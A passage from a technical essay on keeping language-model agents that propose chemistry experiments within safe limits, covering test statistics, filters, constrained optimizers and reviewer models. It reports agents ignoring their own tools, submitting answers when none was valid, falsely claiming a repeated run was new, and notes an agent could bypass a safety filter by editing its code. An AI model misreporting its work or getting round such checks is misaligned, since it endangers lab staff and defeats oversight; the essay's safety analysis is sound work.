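Across all the models, only one of 140 predictions for reactions with yields below 20% came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. GLM-5.3, the model with the best overall score, considered whether an unusual additive might disable the palladium catalyst in one reaction, dismissed the idea as "speculative" and predicted a yield of 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. Dismissing a problem in this way would be more serious if the problem were heat released by the reaction.

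Agents also disregarded results from their own tools. One ranked a structure first after a tool had reported that its formula was wrong. In seven molecular-design tasks, no molecule could meet the requirements and the correct answer was to say so, but the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. An agent allowed to decide which warnings from a reactivity table to take seriously might likewise dismiss correct ones. The 14 models tested did not include the strongest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which would probably do better.

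Neither Crucible nor the tests of Coscientist, ChemCrow and ChemAgent measured how often a freely chosen proposal is hazardous. Li and colleagues warn in their review that a mistake in an agent's text can carry through into a physical experiment, but they give no rate. Claims that these agents are "usually safe" or "often dangerous" therefore rest on impressions. Measuring the rate would require collecting an agent's proposals, including those that people rejected, and having chemists assess each one or testing it in a calorimeter. The rate would also depend on the catalogue, since the same model would be less dangerous with eleven mild reagents than with 1,110.

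### The case for open choice, and a shelf that narrows it

Chemists have good reasons to want an agent that can go beyond a fixed list of ingredients. An optimizer can't find a useful ingredient that people left off its list, but a language model can draw on wide reading to suggest one. A search through only the usual catalysts and bases would not have found the TEMPO that improved OpenAI's Chan–Lam coupling. Kumar and colleagues describe Chemma, a chemistry-trained model that worked with chemists on a previously unreported Suzuki coupling. Within 15 runs they found a suitable ligand and solvent, and they isolated the product in 67% yield.

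The models in both examples needed less freedom than it seems, because the benefit came from their suggestions, and a model can suggest experiments without being free to run them. Chemma chose a ligand and a solvent for one type of reaction, and chemists took part throughout. At OpenAI, chemists decided which proposals the robots would test.

A laboratory can let the agent propose any chemical but limit the robot to the approved substances on its deck. If a campaign starts with 20 substances, there are 190 pairs to look up, which would take a chemist nine afternoons at the earlier rate of 21 pairs an afternoon. If the agent makes a good case for adding another substance, the chemist has 20 new pairs to look up, or about one more afternoon of work. By comparison, adding one substance to the catalogue of 1,110 would create 1,110 new pairs.

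Having a chemist approve the inventory causes delay, and sometimes a missed discovery when the chemist turns down an unfamiliar ingredient that would have worked. The chemist also can't look up each of the 1,140 possible triples of the 20 substances, although many will involve alternatives that never share a vial. Like an identity check, an inventory needs to be paired with a limit on conditions. It works well for ruling out hazards by substance. If there is no sodium hydride on the deck, the robot cannot heat it in DMF, even if the agent has found 665 papers that recommend doing so.

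## Why testing a language model does not bound what it will propose

Restricting an agent to a short list of approved substances removes some hazards before it proposes anything. Testing the agent instead does not rule out any proposal. For example, a laboratory could have chemists read a thousand proposals and connect the agent to the robot if all of them are safe. This test is worth doing, but it only estimates how often the agent goes wrong under the test's conditions.

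### A set and a probability distribution

Write S for the experiments that a chemist allows:

S = every x in the search space for which is_feasible(x) returns true

A constrained optimizer such as Gryffin always returns a member of S, whatever the earlier yields were. For the invented reaction with 60 °C as an extra option, S contains 102 of the 120 possible experiments, and the probability that the optimizer proposes one of the other 18 is zero.

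A language model has no such set. It gives every possible next token a score s, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(sⱼ/τ) over all tokens j)

where τ is the temperature setting. At a temperature of zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the most likely token should in theory always win. Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability at any higher setting, and so does every text. The scores depend on the whole prompt. "1.0 M at 60 °C" might have a probability of one in a billion after one prompt and one in three after another.

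### What a thousand safe proposals prove

Suppose an agent writes an unsafe proposal with probability p each time, independently of the others. The chance that n proposals are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 safe proposals, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the solution of

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 0.3%

For large n, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n. The last column of the table shows this bound applied to 10,080 experiments, the number Maria ran in OpenAI's Chan–Lam campaign.

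| Proposals tested, all safe | 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate | Unsafe proposals in 10,080 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

An agent with a true unsafe-proposal rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of making no unsafe proposals in a 1,000-proposal test. It then has a 63% chance of making at least one in the next 1,000.

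Larger tests soon become impractical if people read the proposals. At three minutes each, a chemist needs 50 hours to read 1,000 proposals and more than seven working years to read 300,000. A program could judge them all in minutes, but a laboratory that has such a program can also use it to stop unsafe proposals.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small test can miss. The study gave five openly available models 313 requests that a model ought to refuse. It concerns misuse, but the same statistics apply to accidents. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

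Some methods can estimate the rate of a rare failure with fewer samples than simple repetition needs. Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of each model that they had altered to misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration, which let them estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which a laboratory that rents a commercial model does not have. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from at most 1,000 test queries to as many as 90,000 later ones. Its forecast of the worst query's risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Both methods are useful for comparing models, but the forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, which is unlikely in a campaign.

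### Every result changes the prompt

In a campaign, the agent's next prompt contains the results of its earlier experiments. In *ActMOF*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose experiments in a simulated search for ways to make a metal–organic framework, a porous crystal built from metal atoms and organic linkers. The simulation was based on 95 real syntheses. Each prompt listed the allowed ranges and up to 45 of the latest experiments with their results, and the model had no other memory of the campaign. A run lasted 39 rounds, and each round had a different prompt.

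Nobody can test all the prompts that might occur. There are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences of ten different experiments from the original 90, before counting the different yields. The risk may also be concentrated in a few prompts. If the unsafe rate is zero for 99 prompts in a campaign, including the opening one, and 20% for the remaining prompt, the campaign has a 20% chance of an unsafe proposal, but a thousand trials of the opening prompt would find none.

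A model's proposals shift with the experimental history in its prompt in a fairly regular way. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, ran five leading models through simulated campaigns on seven published datasets, some of them on chemical reactions. The models overreacted to new results, and their proposals clustered around experiments already listed in the prompt. When the team removed that history, the models explored more widely. The models mentioned exploring in their written reasoning in 92% of cases, but how strongly they stated this intention barely predicted how far their choices strayed from earlier ones.

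Clustering around earlier experiments is cautious only while those experiments are well inside the limit. Suppose the best yield so far came from 0.50 M at 40 °C, where the invented reaction's worst case is just under 82 °C. A small step to 45 °C raises the worst case to about 87 °C. Testing the agent at the start of the campaign, when its history held only cool, dilute mixtures, would not have revealed this. The evidence on clustering is also mixed. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* found that language models spread their choices more widely than Bayesian optimization. The two studies measured exploration differently, so a laboratory can't assume either that its own agent will stay near familiar conditions or that it will leave them.

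### Other words, other models

A test result also depends on the wording of the question. *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models whether each of 148 molecules had failed clinical trials because of toxicity, using four wordings with the same meaning. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 68% correct, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points between wordings, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model that always gave the more common correct answer would have scored 90.5%. The wording probably changed how readily Luna answered "toxic" more than it changed what Luna could work out about a molecule.

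Chemical notation has a similar effect. A molecule can have several correct written forms, and *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, found that the choice of form can change a model's results substantially. In a smaller test on pairs of molecules, *Cloudra* (2026) found that rewriting the molecules in an equivalent notation changed a model's judgement in 4 of 32 comparisons, and reversing the order of the answer options changed it in 6. If a laboratory tests its agent with reagents listed by name and later connects a catalogue that lists them by structure, the agent is working under conditions the laboratory has not tested.

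Changing the model can change how well an agent follows its instructions. Sheng and colleagues sent the same messages to three OpenAI models and told each not to repeat an experiment. GPT-5.5 returned three valid new experiments at the first attempt in 191 of 195 rounds. GPT-4o failed three times in a row in 54 rounds, and GPT-5-mini did so in 70. Almost all the failures were repeats. In one lapse, GPT-5.5 proposed an experiment from the previous round, which was listed in its prompt, and wrote that "this exact condition has not been run". At most ten of GPT-4o's 259 rejected answers could have been outside the permitted ranges, so the models kept to the ranges much better than to the rule against repeats.

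The provider can also change the system behind a model without changing the model's name. Sheng and colleagues recorded the dated version behind each model's name but not the identifier that would have revealed such a change, and they say they cannot rule one out.

### The same prompt twice

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. Commercial servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. When the company used software that removes this effect, all 1,000 texts were identical. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats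 at temperature zero, and in 57% when the prompt varied slightly.

Many of these differences are harmless. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero, all of them correct. The variation matters most when no option has a probability near 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traced it to the token probabilities, which changed noticeably between runs when they were between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly at all near 0 or 1. The probabilities of choosing 40 or 60 °C could easily fall in that middle range.

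Even if the agent always gave the same response to the same prompt, one trial would settle only what it proposes for that prompt. The next experimental result would create a prompt that nobody had tried.

### Low temperature, fixed formats and error bounds

Lowering the temperature is the simplest remedy. According to *M-GATE* (2026), this greatly reduces variance but does not make the output deterministic, and the remaining variation occurs only when the model gives two options nearly equal probability. A lower temperature makes unlikely proposals rarer and likely ones more frequent, so it helps only when the likely proposals are safe.

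Suppose the model is about to write a concentration and, for simplicity, can choose only 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 M, each a single token. Early in the campaign, the scores for these options are 5, 4 and 0. After several results in which stronger mixtures gave more product, the scores are 3, 4 and 5.

| Chance that the model writes 1.0 M | Early prompt | Later prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.5% | 67% |
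| Temperature 0.2 | about 1 in 70 billion | 99% |

Constrained decoding goes further by setting the probability of certain tokens to zero at each step, so the model can write only text that fits a fixed format. Sheng and colleagues used a version of it that forced each answer to contain exactly three experiments of five whole numbers each. A format can also restrict the content, for example by permitting only three temperatures and six catalysts, but separate lists cannot express a joint limit such as T + 83c ≤ 82. To enforce that limit, the format would have to list the 102 allowed experiments and let the model write one of them. The guarantee would then be as good as an optimizer's, because someone would have given the model a search space.

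Another reply is to add a calibrated margin of error to the model's predictions. The usual method, conformal prediction, needs few assumptions about the model. Suppose the model estimates the heats of 99 reactions whose heats have been measured, and we record how far each estimate falls short of the measurement. If the 95th smallest shortfall is 40 kJ per mole, adding 40 to the model's next estimate gives a figure at least as high as the true heat in at least 95% of cases. For the invented reaction, an estimate of 150 kJ per mole becomes 190, the limit becomes T + 106c ≤ 82, and the highest allowed concentration at 40 °C falls from 0.50 to 0.40 M.

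This is a principled way to choose a safety margin, but the 95% is an average over all reactions. The method could be right for nearly every ordinary coupling and wrong for most of the rarer, violent reactions. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) notes that a guarantee for each level of difficulty requires additional techniques, and that open-ended text, which has no fixed list of possible answers, requires further design choices. A stricter guarantee also needs far more data, with at least 9,999 reactions with measured heats needed for a miss rate of one in 10,000.

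The method also assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they could equally well have come in any order. An agent's steps are not exchangeable, because each one depends on the results before it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that applying the standard method separately at every step gives no guarantee for the whole sequence. Some versions of the method tolerate limited departures from exchangeability, but extending them to agents is still an open problem.

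### A filter with the last word

A filter is a fixed program that accepts, changes or rejects a proposal before anything uses it. Suppose the robot receives instructions only from this one:

F(text) = x, if the text translates into an experiment x that belongs to S

F(text) = no run, otherwise

Whatever text the model writes, the robot receives either a member of S or nothing. This guarantee does not depend on the probability p, the prompt, the sampling temperature or the model version. A laboratory could therefore replace the model in the middle of a campaign and keep the same guarantee, though a poor model would waste more attempts.

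Sheng and colleagues' program worked much like this, although its ranges were not hazard limits and the language models' experiments ran only in simulation. It checked each batch against the ranges and the complete list of earlier experiments. If a batch failed, it sent the model an error message and asked again, and after three failures it chose three untried experiments at random. That fallback is sensible for a search, but with a hazard limit, the fallback would have to obey the limit too. For the invented reaction, a random choice from all 120 experiments would break the limit 15% of the time.

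The argument depends on three conditions. The simplest is that there must be no way around the filter. An agent that has the password to the robot's command queue, or can edit the file containing is_feasible, can bypass the filter without any bad intent, for instance while fixing an error. A procedure that Coscientist prints for a person to carry out also bypasses any filter in the software. Some groups have put working filters, known as shields, between the agent and their instruments, and the agent cannot get around them.

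The filter must also translate the agent's text correctly into the variables it checks. An optimizer proposes T and c as numbers, so there is little to translate. But an agent might write "stir at 40 °C for an hour, then heat to 60 °C". A program that reads only the first temperature would accept this at 0.50 M, although the worst-case temperature in the second stage is about 102 °C. It is safer for the robot to work from the checked numbers, not the original text. If the filter misreads the text, the robot will then run a different experiment from the one the agent described, but one that is still in S. The numbers must cover everything that matters, including the order and speed of addition if the chemist relies on them.

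Finally, S has to be correct, for optimizers as well as agents. If the 83 is wrong for the mixture, Gryffin and a filtered agent will both propose dangerous experiments and report that they are allowed, much as SafeOpt fails when its user supplies the wrong rate of change. If S is wrong, asking the agent to try again adds risk, because each retry is another chance to propose an experiment that the filter wrongly accepts.

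S is short enough here for a chemist to check completely, but the filter does not protect against a hazard missing from S. An optimizer that scores only yield would then pursue the highest yield, even if the mixture was dangerous. A language model might avoid that mixture because its training text contained a warning, and testing the model's proposals gives a laboratory the best evidence it can get of whether the model will avoid that hazard.

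## Language models inside a constrained optimizer

A filter can limit an agent's experiments, but it doesn't use the yields to choose better ones. A constrained optimizer does both, but it lacks the chemistry knowledge a language model learns from text. Several groups have tried to combine the two by using a language model for one or more tasks within Bayesian optimization.

### Four jobs for the model

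The first job is choosing the starting experiments. An optimizer starts with no data, so it often begins with random conditions. *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) presents LLAMBO, which describes the problem to a language model in ordinary words and asks it for promising first choices. In tests on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs, LLAMBO helped most early in the search, when there were few results.

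SafeOpt needs starting experiments that are known to be safe, and a model's opinion that they are does not replace a measurement.

The model can also propose candidates throughout the campaign. In *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (2025), the model writes hypotheses about where better results might lie and suggests experiments to test them. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025), the model only names five promising genes or molecules, and a program fills a batch of 128 with the untested candidates from a fixed list whose embeddings are closest to theirs. This method matched or beat standard optimizers. Substances with similar embeddings may not be equally safe, so in a laboratory the safety filter would have to run after the program adds these candidates.

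A third job for the language model is to act as the surrogate or supply its input. LLAMBO gives the model the earlier results and prompts it to estimate how well a new candidate will do. *GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) keeps the Gaussian process and uses a language model to turn each reaction into an embedding, from which the process predicts the yield. It trains the two together, so the embeddings adapt to the measured yields. In a search of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, this system found 43% of the reactions in the top 5% within 50 rounds, compared with 24% with fixed embeddings.

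*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes CAKE, a system in which a language model writes the kernel. A bad kernel normally reduces yield, but in SafeOpt it could invalidate the safety guarantee.

The broadest job for a language model is setting up and supervising a whole campaign. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language and passes it to a second, specialist agent. The specialist writes a Python program that defines the search space and runs the loop, while a separate service stores the results and chooses experiments by Bayesian optimization. The language model steps in again only if something goes wrong or the user changes the goal.

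To test whether this separation helped, Möller and colleagues also tried a version in which the model passed every proposal and result through tool calls. On a mathematical test function whose best possible score is 1, the written program averaged 0.77 and the tool-calling version averaged 0.32, over three runs each.

The researchers then connected Óptima to a robot that pumps reaction mixtures through an illuminated tube. The reaction attached a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom with three fluorines) to a molecule, and the search covered seven variables, including the catalyst, light intensity and time in the reactor. Óptima chose six varied starting experiments, the best of which gave a 30.0% yield. The optimizer then chose seventeen more, which raised the best yield to 58.8%.

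### Propose, parse, filter, rank

A laboratory can use a model's suggestions without giving up the optimizer's guarantee if it processes them in this order:

1. The model reads the results so far and proposes a batch of experiments.
2. A parser turns each proposal into variables, such as substances, temperature, concentration and order of addition. It discards any proposal that it cannot read completely or that names an unapproved substance.
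3. The filter applies the chemist's function, is_feasible, and removes every violation.
4. The acquisition function scores the remaining candidates, and the robot runs the best one.
5. If no candidates remain, the optimizer draws its own from the allowed set and ranks those instead.

Suppose the model makes four proposals for the invented reaction, whose worst-case temperature, T + 83c, must not exceed 82 °C. The small surrogate described earlier scores each proposal, adding a bonus for unfamiliar conditions.

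| Proposal | Worst-case temperature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 M at 60 °C | 143 °C | Filter removes it |
| "A little warmer than last time" | Unknown | Parser discards it |
| 0.40 M at 45 °C, much like an earlier run | 78 °C | Scores 65 |
| 0.20 M at 60 °C, unlike any earlier run | 77 °C | Scores 72, so the robot runs it |

The filtering and ranking don't use the model's written reasons, so the guarantee is the same as Gryffin's and depends on the same conditions.

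The refill in step 5 keeps a poor model from stalling the campaign. Having the optimizer add a few candidates of its own in every round would be sensible, because a model may keep proposing similar ones. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, with 25 variables and 160 experiments, in which the language model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures. A team of chemists explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average.

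The refill can also make the laboratory miss a warning. Suppose the model identifies a hazard that the filter doesn't cover and answers that it would not heat the mixture at all. The parser discards this answer because it contains no temperature or concentration, and the optimizer replaces it with a candidate that scores well on yield. A refusal or a warning should therefore pause the campaign until a person has read it.

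### Rejecting, correcting or constraining a proposal

The filter in step 3 rejects proposals that violate a constraint, but a program could instead change them until they pass or prevent the model from generating them. Suppose the model proposes 1.0 M at 60 °C to get a faster reaction than an earlier run at 0.30 M and 40 °C.

After a rejection, the robot runs nothing, and the model receives the reason and can try again. The retry requires one more model call, which is cheap compared with an experiment. Dragonfly, the optimizer that Hickman and colleagues compared with Gryffin, also relies on rejection to stay within its limits.

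Correcting a proposal produces an experiment at once, but that experiment may no longer test the model's idea. If the program keeps the temperature at 60 °C, the highest allowed concentration is (82 − 60) ÷ 83, or 0.26 M after rounding down. That is more dilute than the run the proposal was meant to improve. If the yield falls, the model may infer that high concentration does not help, although the robot never tested it. The history must therefore record what the robot ran and that the program changed the proposal.

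A different correction rule, the halving procedure that Hickman and colleagues built, gives an experiment at about 0.45 M and 44 °C when applied between the proposal and the run at 0.30 M and 40 °C. The procedure works well in Gryffin, where a candidate is a set of numbers with no accompanying argument.

Correction also moves experiments to the edge of the allowed region, where a small error in the heat of reaction is enough to make them unsafe. Rejection does not, although the model may still propose experiments there.

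Constrained decoding limits the model's answers to the 102 allowed experiments, and the experiment it chooses can depend on which variable it writes first. If it starts with 60 °C, it can then choose only a concentration of 0.1 or 0.2 M. If it starts with 0.5 M, the highest available concentration, it can then go no higher than 40 °C.

| Method | Experiment that results from "1.0 M at 60 °C" |
|---|---|
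| Reject | None, and the model tries again |
| Correct, keeping the temperature | 0.26 M at 60 °C |
| Correct towards the earlier run | 0.45 M at 44 °C |
| Constrained decoding, temperature first | 0.2 M at 60 °C, at most |
| Constrained decoding, concentration first | 0.5 M at 40 °C, at most |

All of these experiments satisfy the limit. Rejection is the easiest to audit because the robot runs only experiments that the model proposed or the optimizer chose.

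A weaker version of constrained decoding is already common. In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, the Carnegie Mellon group used function calling, in which the model fills in a form that lists the valid options. Models still sometimes chose unlisted options. The software treated those answers as missing results and counted them against the experimental budget, which was harmless because no robot was involved. Such a form makes violations rarer, but a laboratory would still need a filter to catch the remaining ones before they are run.

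### What the published systems limit

The published systems do set limits, mostly to keep the search where it might succeed or where the equipment can follow.

| System | What limits the search | How |
|---|---|---|
| LLAMBO | Ranges for the settings of machine-learning programs | The prompt lists them |
| Carnegie Mellon comparison | Options that chemists had already tested | A form lists them, and only measured reactions have results |
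| Óptima with the flow reactor | The operator's ranges for doses, and the light settings the lamp offers | The campaign program and the robot's software |
| Gryffin | Any rule the chemist can program | The optimizer tests every candidate |

*Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that LLAMBO's prompts include the permitted settings and ask for answers in a fixed format, which a program then reads. This setup is enough when a bad answer only wastes some computing time.

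Óptima's flow reactor uses real chemicals, and its software is stricter. A service called RoBridge checks each request against the robot's current capabilities and rejects invalid ones. For example, the operator had listed light intensity as any value from 0 to 100%, but the lamp had only five settings, and Óptima adopted those after reading RoBridge's description. A check on units and ranges can catch a setting the lamp lacks, but it doesn't calculate how hot a mixture could become.

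None of the ranges in the first three rows is a hazard bound like T + 83c ≤ 82, but Hickman and colleagues do list safety, equipment limits and the chemist's preferences as reasons for known constraints. The optimization service behind Óptima also accepts constraints, so adding a heat limit would take little programming, though finding the correct heat of reaction is harder.

### When the model writes the limits

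An agent that sets up a campaign may also write its search space, and the optimizer then follows any mistake in it. In a harmless example, one of Óptima's campaigns aimed to mix ethanol and a detergent so that a droplet would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The search space allowed up to 60% ethanol, but the robot could only reach about 50% with the available stock solutions and well volumes.

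When the optimizer suggested 60% ethanol, the attempt failed. The program the specialist agent had written recorded every failure as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. This steered the optimizer away from ethanol, and its next eight suggestions all stayed below 20%. Later, the program also recorded 180° for two promising mixtures with 30–36% ethanol, because a slightly displaced lamp had spoiled the measurements.

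Óptima eventually identified the faulty rule and proposed treating failures as missing data, which the operator approved. The best angle in the search was 67.8°, at the highest ethanol content the robot could reach.

A laboratory could make the same mistake with a hazard limit by recording each forbidden mixture as a yield of zero. The optimizer would avoid safe conditions near the limit, where the best yields often are. It could also still propose forbidden mixtures, because a zero yield is only a soft constraint. The procedure above keeps rejected proposals out of the yield data.

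An error in the limit itself could be more serious. Suppose a model writes the function for the invented reaction but uses water's heat capacity instead of the solvent's. The function becomes T + 36c ≤ 82, and all 120 experiments in the enlarged search space satisfy it, including the 18 that could go above the solvent's boiling point.

Errors are also concentrated in fewer campaigns when the model writes the limits instead of proposing the runs. If a model makes one unsafe proposal in a hundred, a campaign of 100 runs will contain one on average. If it instead writes one limit per campaign and gets one in a hundred wrong, only about one campaign in a hundred is affected, but the filter may approve dangerous runs throughout that campaign.

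Even so, a model-written limit is much easier to check than a hundred model-written experiments. It may be a single line, which a chemist can read before the campaign starts and test on a few cases with known answers. For the invented reaction, the function should allow 0.25 M and reject 0.50 M at 60 °C. The version with water's heat capacity allows both, so the second case exposes the error. A person should choose these cases and work out the answers, because a model that used the wrong heat capacity once may use it again in its own tests.

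The review must also cover later changes. In a computer search for laser materials, Óptima started with 360 possible molecules, then expanded the list to 2,592 using a rule based on the best results so far. This was useful and involved no chemicals, but in a laboratory the same step would add substances that nobody had checked. In the system described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the agent drafts the limits of a campaign, and an expert must approve them before the agent may act on them.

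Möller and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much the set-up depends on the model that writes it. They had eight models act as the specialist, always with the same optimization service, and gave each run 60 experiments. On a set of 1,728 reactions with known yields, the average best yield ranged from 73% with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 100% with GPT-5.4. Each average rests on three runs at most, and the team had developed the system with GPT-5.4, which probably favoured that model. More relevant to safety, 7 of the 48 runs broke the simple, explicit rule to use exactly 60 experiments, which shows that instructions alone do not guarantee compliance.

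### Where models beat optimizers

The safe procedure is worth using only if the model proposes better experiments than the optimizer would find alone. The Carnegie Mellon comparison tested this with 18 language models and six versions of Bayesian optimization on six sets of published reactions, each with 648 to 5,684 measurements. Every method ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each set.

The strongest models matched or outperformed Bayesian optimization on the five sets with a single goal. Their lead was clearest on the Buchwald–Hartwig set and on one for reductive amination (another way of forming carbon–nitrogen bonds), where good conditions were harder to find. On one of the Suzuki sets, random choice came close to the best result, so that set is a weak test of any method. Bayesian optimization did better on the sixth set, a Chan–Lam coupling in which the aim was to make one product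 while avoiding another.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether models learn from experimental results or rely on what they already know. Their agents searched for genes that affect a chosen cell behaviour, testing 128 genes in each of five rounds. In some runs, the team shuffled the results so each gene was paired with another gene's measurement. On one dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 relevant genes with the true results and 57.6 with the shuffled ones. True results helped similarly little with the other datasets and models.

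The agents were not necessarily poor searchers. Even with shuffled results, Claude's totals are higher than those of both standard methods on three of the five gene datasets, which suggests that its advantage came from knowledge gained in training. The evidence on learning from results is still mixed, since Akke, Yang and colleagues found that newer models overreact to new results. *FGSS-BO* (2026) reports a similar test in which only part of the system received shuffled data. The test showed no clear difference, but with six pairs of runs on one task, it could have missed a moderate one.

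A model whose choices depend little on results may also fail to respond to warning signs in them. If three runs in a row warm up more than expected, a laboratory can't count on the model to choose more cautious experiments. It is safer to have a program compare the measured temperature with a threshold and stop the campaign if the temperature exceeds it.

Training data complicates all of these comparisons. Two of the six reaction sets date from 2018, so the models' training text could easily have covered them. The Carnegie Mellon group notes that the models also did well on a recently published set of amide couplings (reactions that join an acid to an amine), which was probably not in that text. This is reasonable evidence against simple memorization, although the preprint behind the set dates from 2024 and amide coupling is one of the most thoroughly studied reactions in chemistry. On the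 less familiar Chan–Lam reaction, several models improved when given the paper that reported the data, which suggests that they depend heavily on exposure to relevant text.

The results on Óptima's flow reactor come from new physical experiments, though the robot's builders had already published the reaction. People using Bayesian optimization on the same robot reached a yield of 70.9% in 50 experiments, while Óptima reached 58.8% in 23. For the same spending on materials, the people reached 63.9%. Óptima's campaign cost 13% less overall, even though it spent $110 on model use, more than it spent on the chemistry.

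The most useful finding for safety may be that the models' advantage was in choosing from lists of options, mostly reagents. All six sets in the Carnegie Mellon comparison consisted of such lists, and the group recommends Bayesian optimization for continuous variables. These include temperature and concentration, the two variables in T + 83c ≤ 82. A laboratory could therefore let the model choose among approved reagents and leave the temperature and concentration to the optimizer, with a separate limit for each permitted combination of reagents.

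## A second language model as safety reviewer

A limit for each permitted combination of reagents covers only the hazards its author considered. If the invented reaction also gave off gas, the function T + 83c ≤ 82 would still allow it in a sealed vial. A chemist reading the plan would probably notice the sealed vial. A language model might too, since its training text contains many warnings about sealed vessels. Several groups have built a language model into the step that checks a plan.

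A reviewer model works much as the proposer does. Software puts the plan into the model's prompt with an instruction such as "list the hazards, then answer run or stop". The model writes both, and the software holds the plan back if the verdict is "stop". Like a proposal, the verdict can change with the wording of the plan or between reviews of the same plan.

### Reviewers in working systems

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a commercial robot. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, the software gives the finished protocol and a checklist to a language model, and can repeat the check until the model finds no more errors. The team ran 20 versions of the system ten times each on five experiments. Using the checklist made the procedures more correct, while checks without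 it were better at catching wrong amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps, such as adding extra water.

Extra water only dilutes the product in most mixtures, but it would react violently with the aluminium chloride that Coscientist's ibuprofen route called for. A reviewer can therefore create a hazard only if it is allowed to edit plans, not just stop them. The AutoLabs checklist covers matters such as units, timing and transfers between plates. None of the items R&D World lists concerns heat, pressure or incompatible substances. The laboratory keeps a human review before the robot starts.

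Other systems use databases for the safety check. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes an agent that picks from many scientific tools and has a built-in safety module. In one demonstration, the module identified a reaction's product, 4-chlorophenol, as toxic and warned the user to handle it carefully. Two other agent designs gave no such warning on the same kind of task. One was Reflexion, in which a model criticizes its own earlier attempts, so self-criticism aimed at finishing a task did not produce a hazard warning. The comparison is otherwise weak because neither rival had a safety step. Like the output of ChemCrow's safety tools, the warning was based on the product's identity and would have been the same at any concentration. Nanowerk (2025) describes SciGuard, which also consults guidelines and chemical safety databases before a request goes through, but its purpose is to stop misuse.

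El Agente Seguro is aimed more directly at accidents. Kang, Leong and colleagues published it on the preprint server ChemRxiv in June 2026 and call it an agent for chemical safety. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, which shares several authors with it, suggests that El Agente Seguro could assess the hazards before a chemist approves the limits of a campaign. The software checks in that study control which actions reach the instrument, but they do not judge whether an experiment is hazardous. The study had not yet connected the two systems.

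Reviewing a campaign once, before it starts, causes fewer interruptions than reviewing every run. If a reviewer wrongly objects to one harmless plan in ten, reviewing a thousand runs separately causes about a hundred interruptions, while a single review delays one campaign in ten. The chemist also has one hazard report to read carefully instead of a thousand. But a hazard the reviewer misses at the start may be present in every run that follows, and the review no longer applies once the agent changes a reagent.

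### How models score on laboratory safety

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this ability that covers ordinary laboratory work. Its later version, described in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, has 765 multiple-choice questions, plus 3,128 open-ended questions built from 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The questions test whether models can identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences.

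In the June 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 65.5% for people with some laboratory training, but no model scored above 70% on hazard identification.

The second result is closer to a reviewer's work, because a reviewer has to think of the hazards in a plan, while a multiple-choice question only requires the model to recognize the right answer. If a plan contains four hazards and the model finds each with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, it lists all four only 24% of the time. If finding any one of them is enough to stop the plan, the model fails to stop it less than 1% of the time. Most dangerous plans in an optimization campaign probably contain only one hazard, so 70% is the more useful figure, and a reviewer model with that detection rate would let through 30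 of every 100 dangerous plans.

A test of advice for emergency crews gives lower scores. Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025), in *ChEmREF*, drew on the 1,035 hazardous chemicals in the guidebook that American first responders carry. They tested six models in three ways:

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a formula, number or synonym into a common name, or the reverse | 68.0% | GPT-4o |
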